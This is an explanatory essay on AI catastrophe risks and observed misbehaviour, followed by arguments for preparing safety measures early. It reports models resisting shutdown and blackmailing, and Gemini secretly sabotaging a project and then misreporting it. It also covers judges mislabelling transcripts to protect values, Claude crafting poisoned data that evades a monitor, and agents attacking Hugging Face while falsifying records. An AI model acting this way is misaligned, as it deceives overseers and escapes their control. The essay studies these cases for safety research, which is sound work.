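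Automated research adds the risk that a misaligned system could corrupt the successors it helps to build. Bostrom's point about keeping final goals suggests it might do this because a successor with the same goals would continue to pursue them, while a properly aligned one would not. The system might plant misleading examples in the training data, weaken the tests its successor must pass, or deliberately do poor work on alignment. Blocking its access to its own code may not help, since Omohundro expected a capable system to get around such barriers by building other agents to do the work.

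A misaligned system that tried to pass its goals to a successor would face some of the same difficulties as its developers, because the successor may learn something else. But it could do damage without copying its goals. Even a system with no plan might produce safety research that looks convincing but is wrong. Developers who relied on that research would then approve a successor they should have rejected, and that successor would help evaluate the next one. The faster the generations follow one another, the less time people have to find the original fault.

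### When institutions fail

The remaining failures can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its user wants. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) criticise the common view that everything depends on alignment and that aligned AI would solve all other problems. They expect rapid technological change to bring other hard decisions in quick succession, including who may control superintelligence, how to deal with new weapons, and what rights digital minds should have.

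People could gradually lose influence over society without an accident or anyone intending harm. A company might let AI make its purchasing decisions because AI makes them better, and its competitors would have to follow. Courts, ministries and armies might do the same for equally good reasons. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who wrote about this "gradual disempowerment" in 2025, argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to take some account of what they want. If AI supplies the labour, wealth and defence, this pressure weakens. People might live comfortably and keep the right to vote but have little influence on what happens.

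Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as an existential outcome only if people lose both their influence and any realistic way to recover it. Delegation alone is not enough, since people who hand decisions to doctors or pilots can usually take them back. Proponents of the scenario therefore have to explain why voters or governments would not reverse course when they saw what was happening. One possible reason is that each country or company would fall behind if it reversed alone.

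A small group could also take power deliberately. Pinker thought an evil genius would probably fail, partly because he would have to recruit conspirators who were all secretive, loyal and competent. This is a real obstacle for human plotters, but AI could remove it. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan or resign. A leader whose army and civil service were largely obedient AI would not have to worry about either. Alignment would not prevent this if it meant only that AI obeys whoever controls it. A company or government far ahead in AI would be especially dangerous, because nobody else would have comparable systems to resist it with.

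Misuse requires less ambition than a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention new biological weapons and swarms of drones. In these cases the AI follows its instructions correctly and gives somebody knowledge or labour that used to be scarce. The danger of misuse grows as more people get access, but the danger of a coup grows when very few people have it, so policies that reduce one may increase the other.

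Competition can make all of these failures more likely. A developer may recognise a risk and still release a system because it expects a rival to release one first. A state that expects another to gain a decisive military lead through AI may cut its own safety work to keep up, or attack before the lead becomes permanent. Both sides might prefer to go slowly but be unable to trust each other to do so.

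### Which failures need superintelligence?

Many of the failures can begin with systems much weaker than superintelligence. Their likely scale depends on how capable AI is and what route its development takes.

| Failure | Does it need superintelligence? | When is it most likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Perverse instantiation and gamed rewards | No, though a catastrophe would need a very capable system | When developers train AI to maximise a score |
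| Goal misgeneralisation | No, though a catastrophe would need a very capable system | When AI meets conditions unlike its training |
| Infrastructure profusion | Yes, on a planetary scale | When one system is far ahead of all rivals |
| Mind crime | No, but it needs very detailed simulated minds | With whole brain emulation |
| Treacherous turn | Probably, to overpower humanity | When one system, or many copies of it, gains a large lead |
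| Corrupted successors | No, only AI that does much of the research | With recursive self-improvement |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | When AI replaces human labour in most institutions |
| Seizure of power | No, only AI that can replace officials and soldiers | When one group is far ahead |
| Misuse | No | When dangerous abilities are cheap and widely available |
| Conflict between states | No | When a small lead could become decisive |

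Of the paths to superintelligence, whole brain emulation changes the risks most. Bostrom noted that an emulation might inherit the motives of the original person, so its designers would not have to specify human values from scratch. But scanning errors or later enhancements could corrupt those motives, and an accurate copy of a ruthless person would also be ruthless. Emulation also makes mind crime a more pressing concern, because the emulations might suffer.

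Shared mistakes are a safety problem in a collective of AI agents that includes copies of one model, because an error that would be local in a human organisation could appear everywhere at once. Rivalry between different systems might prevent any one of them from taking over, but it could also speed up the competition that weakens safeguards.

### What lies between a failure and extinction?

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. MIRI argues that such a system would very likely pursue goals, that the goals would very likely be wrong, and that this would be lethal. Sienicki and Sienicki do not predict extinction. They ask what else has to happen after something goes wrong, and describe a typical sequence:

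1. An AI system fails, or somebody misuses it.
2. This has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. Civilisation as a whole suffers a catastrophe.
6. Efforts to preserve or rebuild what matters also fail.
7. The loss becomes permanent.

Each step needs its own evidence, because people have a chance to interrupt the sequence at each one. A misaligned system may lack the permissions to do harm. Tests may reveal a dangerous ability before release, though this helps only if the company acts on the results. If a failure spreads from the power grid to communications and food supplies, backup systems may contain it. But these barriers can fail together, for example if the emergency services rely on the network that the failure has brought down.

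Even a worldwide collapse would not be extinction. People live in many different places, and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment. They write the total risk as

P(E) = P(C) · (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where E is any of the three outcomes, C is a civilisation-wide catastrophe caused by AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if that catastrophe happens. With invented figures, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of avoiding a permanent outcome afterwards would make the first term 1%. The second term covers cases with no such catastrophe, gradual disempowerment among them. The equation is only a way of keeping accounts, and the paper estimates none of the probabilities.

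A misaligned superintelligence worries many researchers more than an accident does because it might pursue survivors, which an infrastructure failure would not do. An agent that seeks resources and security might do so because, as Bostrom observed, people are made of usable matter and could threaten its plans. That would explain how a catastrophe could continue to extinction, but only if the agent has such goals and enough power to overcome every remaining barrier. Nobody has shown that current systems could do this. For permanent disempowerment, the hardest step is explaining why people, who would still be alive, could never regain control.

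## Which of these failures have been observed in real systems?

Researchers have documented AI systems gaming their rewards, hiding their actions from their overseers, and sabotaging work they objected to. Nobody has observed a treacherous turn, and no system has come close to overpowering humanity. Gradual disempowerment and seizures of power involve whole societies, so researchers can learn little about them by testing individual models.

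The evidence comes from training accidents, controlled experiments and incidents outside the laboratory. Experiments can show what causes a behaviour, but their scenarios are often artificial. It is usually harder to find out why a real incident happened.

### A penalty that made a model quieter about cheating

Today's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating, such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's chain of thought.

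Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61% during training. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were about four times as many silent ones by the end:

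1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning them. Training may simply have made certain words less likely, so this does not show that the model meant to hide anything. The run was also small, and no production model came out of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

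Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call "emergent misalignment". In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then started to misbehave in other ways. When Anthropic had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

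### Training data that passes inspection

An AI system trying to corrupt its successor might have to get harmful training data past the developers' checks. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether a Claude model could do this. They told it to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen training data. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

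Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* that Claude evaded Anthropic's monitor in every run of the experiment. The monitor applied its threshold to each example separately, and Claude found data that stayed below the threshold but still did harm. Models trained on this data sought more autonomy and drafted exemptions from compliance rules. Anthropic reproduced the effect in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B.

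The study shows that this kind of screening can fail, but not that a model would choose to defeat it, because Claude was following instructions. Screening is also only one of Anthropic's defences. An outside attacker might never get to practise against the monitor, but an AI system that does much of a company's research might get that chance, because it could be helping to build or run the monitor.

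### Acting against instructions to protect a goal

Several experiments have tested whether models resist shutdown. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) reports that multiple leading models resisted shutdown to complete their tasks, and some disabled the shutdown program 89% of the time. This behavior resembles that of Omohundro's chess robot, but a model that has learned to finish every task might resist shutdown without having a general aim of surviving.

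In other 2025 experiments, models blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. They looked for new failures and found one in a simulated AI company. The model under test works as a research agent on a project to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The agent learns from the project's records that it has already objected on welfare grounds and that the project leader has overruled it.

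In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the planned change had no effect, then reported that everything had worked. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Most of these models sometimes intervened openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

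Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario repeatedly, especially against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, until they found something interesting, so the result for Gemini doesn't measure how often it sabotages real work. Even within this scenario, 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74% (95% interval).

Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues gives clearer evidence about motive. Developers increasingly use AI models as judges to grade other models' behaviour, and some of these grades feed into training. The researchers gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused for ethical reasons to follow an instruction, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The judge only had to say whether the model had complied, and the right answer was always no. The researchers varied one sentence about how the answer would be used.

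| What the judge read about the use of its label | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" examples will train future models not to refuse | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" examples will serve as the bad examples instead | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. In some cases the judge acknowledged the refusal in its written reasoning, then explained that an honest label would train away good behaviour. This is close to what Bostrom expected of an agent protecting its own final goals, except that the judge is protecting a future model's values.

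Giving Mythos Preview a stricter definition of compliance cut its wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, mainly because it then usually declined to give any label, which Anthropic's rules allow. When judges could formally decline under the original definition, some still gave wrong labels, including Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7% of cases. Models from other companies mislabelled far less often in the original experiment, with rates between 1.1% and 14.4% for the four that Lynch and colleagues highlight. However, the transcripts concerned values that Claude models hold especially strongly, so other models might fail on other subjects.

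Lynch and colleagues also tested a kind of misuse in which a fictional company founder asked an AI agent to help him hide from investors a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In another run, GPT-5.5 recognised the fraud and contacted the investors from the founder's own laptop, although he had told it to stop acting. OpenAI's rules prohibit this too, even though it may look more ethical, and it would be a serious mistake if the founder were innocent.

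### Are the tests too artificial?

The usual objection is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that this puts many of Anthropic's conclusions about Claude 4 in doubt. Anthropic's report showed that the model sometimes recognised it was being evaluated, but the company measured how common this was by counting only spontaneous mentions, and only in one kind of test. That count would miss any case where the model noticed but didn't mention it.

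Suspecting a test could make a model behave worse or better. It might sabotage a fictional project because it treats the scenario as a story, or behave perfectly because it knows that people are watching. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, which was more often than any other model. It hid its sabotage in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The difference is too small to show whether suspicion made sabotage more likely.

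Google DeepMind has tried to make its tests more realistic. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026), Gemini models worked on coding tasks in the codebases that Google's alignment researchers use. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains that the researchers planted no weaknesses. The task itself gave the model a chance to sabotage a safeguard, such as the program that monitors its chain of thought. Krakovna and colleagues found no unprompted scheming in a real internal setting, and the models rarely suspected a test. When prompts gave the models a hidden goal or encouraged them to be more goal-directed, they sometimes attempted sabotage.

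Newer models have also passed tests of this kind. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave four Claude models safety research tasks and a chance to undermine them quietly, and that none did so unprompted.

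These results are good evidence that today's models don't routinely look for chances to undermine their developers. But models can still break rules in ordinary work. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, taken from an official Google tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the agent identified the rule that applied and a way to obey it, but it broke the rule and concealed this from the user. This is a single case, but nobody had designed the situation to tempt the model.

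It is also hard to tell deception from bad habits. *Why do models task game* examines models, mainly DeepSeek V4 Pro, that misreport their work. Their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, only something like a decision to summarise what they have done. Models that cheat more on long tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, so some apparent deception may come from a general tendency to produce whatever looks plausible.

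### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known incident happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published the results of its internal investigation on 26 August. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published their own findings the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

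OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered an unapproved way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

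The test's design contributed to what happened. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, and agents that got one of these often started looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the group.

The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined it because they thought it would help with the cheating and because they were generally inclined to help one another. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that their training had included cooperation with other agents in some cases. If that was the cause, the incident would also be goal misgeneralisation, but the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

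At least 96 transcripts contained false records of the agents' own actions. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. The incident is therefore strong evidence of large-scale reward gaming and a failure of oversight, but not of a lasting goal of gaining power, since their aim was to get a passing score.

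The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but the company set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

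### Other incidents

Claude models have also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. These incidents may therefore reflect a false belief about the situation more than a willingness to do harm. That explanation does not cover a separate UK test, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

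Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which suggests that such incidents are rare. But Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial filter had flagged for signs of internet access, so the search would have missed misbehaviour that left no such signs. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

At least one incident happened in everyday use. Lynch and colleagues report that after a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Nobody can calculate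 a rate from that count without knowing how many tasks agents completed normally.

### What can present systems tell us about stronger ones?

Bad behaviour in present systems shows that current training methods can produce it, but not that it will get worse. Developers can reduce a failure once they know how to measure it, as Anthropic did with blackmail. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems design training to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced all ten and worked on a test the AI systems had not used when designing them.

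Failures that nobody has thought to test for are harder to fix. Qureshi describes a finding by Owain Evans's research group that Claude gave a lower chance of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A bias like this is easy to miss because each answer looks reasonable on its own. Evans considers today's alignment a success for chatbots but far too unreliable for systems that will make more important decisions.

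Agents need to be much more reliable when many of them are running. The ten models that never hid their sabotage in 200 runs could, taken together, still do so at a rate of up to about 1.5% (95% upper limit). Among 10,000 agents in the same situation, that would mean up to 150 agents hiding sabotage. Real work rarely resembles that scenario, so the actual number is probably much lower, but companies already run that many agents. The Hugging Face agents also achieved things together that none could have done alone, which tests of single agents would not have revealed.

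The Hugging Face attack surprised even people who study these risks. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Researchers could reconstruct the motives in these cases largely because the models wrote down their plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should intervene "subtly", and the Hugging Face agents discussed their cheating at length. Stronger systems may not leave such a record. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is already unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because no test for that ability existed yet.

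## Why might safety have to be ready before the capability exists?

AI developers have mostly learned about safety from things that went wrong. Anthropic reduced blackmail by its models after they tried it in experiments, and investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack afterward. People who want safety work finished, or well advanced, before superintelligence exists expect this method to fail at some point. They give six main reasons. A mistake might be irreversible, tests of weak systems might not predict how strong ones behave, and progress might be too fast for people to respond. Some safeguards take years to build, opportunities to act may disappear, and competition may push developers to skip safety work they have postponed.

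### Only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He meant the first time anybody runs a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Developers can retrain a weaker system if it has the wrong goals, but they may not be able to retrain one that can overpower them.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares this to launching a space probe, which nobody can visit to repair. The engineers of the Mars lander Viking 1 designed it to receive software updates by radio so that they could correct mistakes. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The mistake had disabled their means of correcting mistakes, and retraining and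 off switches could fail in the same way. MIRI adds that, unlike a space probe, a capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to disable these controls.

Many mistakes with AI would be survivable, but Yudkowsky considers that irrelevant. In 1940 France could lose a battle without losing the war, and it had built the Maginot Line to prepare for a German invasion. But everything it had learned and built since the previous war amounted to one try, because France could not go back and extend the line after German troops had come through the Ardennes forest and the country had fallen.

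Irreversibility alone does not make disaster likely. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith imagines a small experiment near a supervolcano. If it caused an eruption that killed everyone, nobody could learn from the mistake, but this is so improbable that the experiment might still be reasonable. People also sometimes succeed at very difficult things the first time, as when they landed on the Moon after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. The argument therefore also has to show that failure is reasonably likely and that developers cannot practise for superintelligence in the same way.

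Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a critical try. The simplest kind would never happen if no single AI system could ever take over the world, and he thinks people should aim for that by spreading power widely and strengthening defences. A takeover by several systems together is harder to rule out. People may need superintelligent AI to defend their computers against other superintelligent AI, and these systems could then collectively have enough power to take over. Carlsmith thinks AI agents will probably have that much power eventually if development continues. They might even disempower people without coordinating, for example if a war gave many of them an opportunity at once.

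Preventing secret communication between agents would help, but OpenAI failed to prevent it before the Hugging Face attack.

### Do tests of weak systems carry over to strong ones?

Developers can safely run a test only if failing it would not be catastrophic, so the tests always differ from the situation that matters most. MIRI compares this to testing whether somebody would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know others are watching.

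Running many tests does not remove the difference between a test and a real chance to overpower humanity. If a system behaves well in 10,000 randomly chosen cases, its developers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.03% of cases of that kind. Such a chance would be unlike any of the tested cases, so the figure would not apply to it.

Such differences can be fatal even without deception. In 1993 NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky points out that tests on Earth could not have reproduced those months exactly. NASA also understood the physics of its probe far better than anyone understands the inside of a large neural network.

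Deception makes the problem worse, because a system planning a treacherous turn would behave well until it was strong enough to win. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a system has dangerous goals. A dangerous system would give itself away in half of all tests, and a safe one would always pass. After ten independent tests with good results, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to

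0.2 × 0.5^10 / (0.2 × 0.5^10 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02%.

If a dangerous system could recognise every test, it would pass them all. An initial 20% chance that the system was dangerous would then still be 20% after a thousand good results. Tests are therefore most informative while systems are bad at recognising them or at hiding their intentions.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay quote the alignment researcher Sam Marks, who suggested that AI may start to deceive people before it can do so competently, giving developers some chances to learn. The evidence so far supports this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote down its plan to subtly sabotage a project. The commenters also quote Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who expects people to learn a lot about alignment through experiments and trial and error.

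Yudkowsky agrees that work on weaker systems is useful but denies that it will be enough, given how much changes once AI could kill everyone. One commenter replied that the disagreement is about how much of that work carries over to more capable systems, and that historical comparisons cannot settle it. That seems right. Researchers can check whether a fix for one generation of models still works on the next, but they have no safe way to check whether it will work on a system that could take over.

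### Progress that is too fast for people

Ord lists four ways in which recursive self-improvement could be extremely dangerous:

- It would probably speed up the development of AI capabilities more than it sped up safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's ability to understand and respond.
- A single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all later ones.
- Capabilities would rise further from one release to the next, so society could not learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate power.
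- The leading AI system would be further ahead of a rival a few months behind, which makes it more likely that one winner takes everything.

The last two follow from arithmetic. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a three-month gap between two models, or between two companies, would represent as much progress as two and a half years does today.

The speedup matters because it would be uneven, with technology speeding up more than human thought. If everything in history had happened ten times as fast, including human thought, events would have turned out the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining instead that the past century's technology arrived on schedule, but people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had far less time to understand each invention before having to make decisions about it.

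MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the government would have taken a different and much riskier course.

Physical defences may also fall behind. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and inject them one at a time. In cybersecurity, by contrast, attack and defence are both mostly digital and might speed up together.

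AI could also accelerate safety research and advise governments. How much this helps depends on whether people can trust the results, and on how much of the work still has to wait for human decisions or physical processes.

### Safeguards that take years

Even at today's pace, some preparations take longer than others. Let L be the time it takes to build a safeguard, and W the time between clear evidence of a danger and the danger itself. Waiting for the evidence works only if

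L < W.

In Chan and colleagues' worked example of an intelligence explosion, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. If a government started setting up a regulator when the acceleration began and took three years to do it, the regulator would open long after the period it was meant to supervise.

More money or workers cannot always shorten L. Countries have to negotiate a treaty before they can ratify it, and inspectors need training before they can inspect. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that politicians and chief executives usually hold their positions for years, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion starts will probably still be in charge when it ends. They will also rely heavily on what they already know about AI, because they will have little time to study.

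Rules also add delays. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one reason may have been a requirement to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Faster research would not have shortened that notice period, but somebody could have changed the rule before the pandemic.

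The time needed for the technical work is much less clear. MIRI thinks it could easily take several generations of researchers to learn how to align superintelligence, which would rule out leaving the work until the last moment. MIRI bases this judgement on its own experience of the problem, and AI may be able to do much of the research far faster than people. The lead-time argument is therefore strongest for laws, institutions and physical defences, and weaker for research that AI could do.

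### Opportunities that disappear

Some steps have to be taken early because people would later be unable or unwilling to take them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement between the United States and China to share power and resources after one of them builds superintelligence. Suppose one country thinks it has a 20% chance of winning everything. A guaranteed 20% share gives it the same amount on average without the risk of ending up with nothing, so it should prefer the guarantee if each additional gain matters less to it than the one before. After winning, it would no longer have this reason to share.

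The same applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules against one person or small group taking complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that power from AI, those people will have more reason to oppose the rules and more ability to block them.

An early agreement is of little use if the winner can break it. It would have to bind a country that had superintelligence when its rival did not, for example by preventing either side from getting that far ahead. Nobody has shown how to do this reliably, but negotiating the agreement would be even harder once one country already had superintelligence.

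Society could also lose options gradually. MIRI warns that governments will find it harder to shut down advanced AI as the economy comes to depend on it, and that there may be little time left to keep critical infrastructure independent. Early rules can have lasting effects too. The last major international agreement on outer space has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years, which is a reason both to make good rules early and to worry about making bad ones.

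### Competition

A developer may plan to postpone safety work until it becomes necessary, but that is probably when a delay would hurt the developer most. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six extra months to train its next model safely. It would lose its lead if it took that time. If researchers had already developed and tested the safe method, the delay might be only a few weeks, and the company would be much more likely to accept it. Early work therefore reduces the safety tax, the extra cost or delay of building a system safely.

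One careful company cannot solve the problem. As MIRI points out, it can stop when it recognises a danger, but less cautious companies may continue. Companies would find it easier to stop together if they could check that their rivals had stopped too, and Chan and colleagues recommend preparing tools for these checks in advance.

Starting safety work early makes it easier, but commercial pressure can still affect it, so someone has to protect it from competing demands. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control superintelligence, and it disbanded the team ten months later after a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said the company had given it far too few resources.

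### Too early to know, too late to act

All six arguments favour acting early, but acting early has a serious disadvantage because people know least about a technology before it exists. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its harms. By the time they know the harms, the technology is so embedded in society that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

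The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" that governments face with AI. Measures based on weak evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to protect people.

Developers can restrict AI too early, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The company at first withheld the model because it feared malicious uses, according to its document *How we think about safety and alignment*. Language models of that time were barely coherent, and much stronger ones are now freely available. Withholding GPT-2 did little harm, but similar restrictions on a more useful system could do much more.

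Collingridge's solution was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, this favours measures such as reporting requirements, emergency plans and the ability to pause development, because they keep options open whether the danger proves large or small. Superintelligence is an unusually hard case for this approach because nobody could reverse the feared mistake.

### What if progress is gradual?

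The strongest reply to the case for early preparation is that AI will improve step by step, and people will learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Aviation safety developed this way. In 1954 two Comet airliners, the first passenger jets to enter service, broke up in flight within three months of each other. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers designed later aircraft to avoid the same weakness. Nobody could have written today's safety rules before the first flight in 1903, and a programme that tried would probably have studied the wrong problems.

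Christiano argued influentially in 2018 that AI would develop gradually. Because AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, he expected them to build a slightly worse version of any very powerful system first, and he expected that version to have already changed the world. Some people expected a sudden jump instead, because humans are much more capable than chimpanzees despite having fairly similar brains. Christiano replied that chimpanzees are a poor comparison because evolution had not been selecting them for the ability to develop technology.

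Recent progress mostly fits a gradual path to superintelligence. AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, and had apparently helped double the company's pace of progress, well before anyone built superintelligence. A new paradigm could still cause a jump in capabilities.

But Christiano's "slow takeoff" is slow only by comparison. He defined it as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, while an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. He expected the transition to take only a few years and warned that people could easily mishandle it unless they prepared. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) makes the same point with Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but would be terrifying to ski down. It describes a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being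 able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

OpenAI uses gradual progress to justify "iterative deployment", which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from their use. It used to think of AGI as a sudden event that people could only practise for, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series. The company argues that releasing weaker systems gives society time to adapt and reveals dangers that theory would miss. It also cautions that lessons from earlier models are useful for later ones but not definitive.

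OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the method worked. The company gave some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model kept looking for ways around restrictions, and once got past them to publish results it had been told to post only on an internal channel. OpenAI's usual tests had missed this behaviour, partly because they were designed for shorter tasks. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's memory for instructions and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only minor cases. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

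This is good evidence for releasing systems in stages, but it also supports the argument about testing. Changing how long the model worked exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI could correct them because the model had done little damage and the company could still switch it off. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test. If a system were dangerous enough, the first critical try could take place inside a company, and a careful plan for public release would not help.

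### Which arguments remain?

Gradual progress weakens some of the six arguments much more than others.

| Reason to prepare early | What gradual progress changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Only one try | People can learn from more survivable mistakes first | Some system, or group of systems, may still be the first that could take over |
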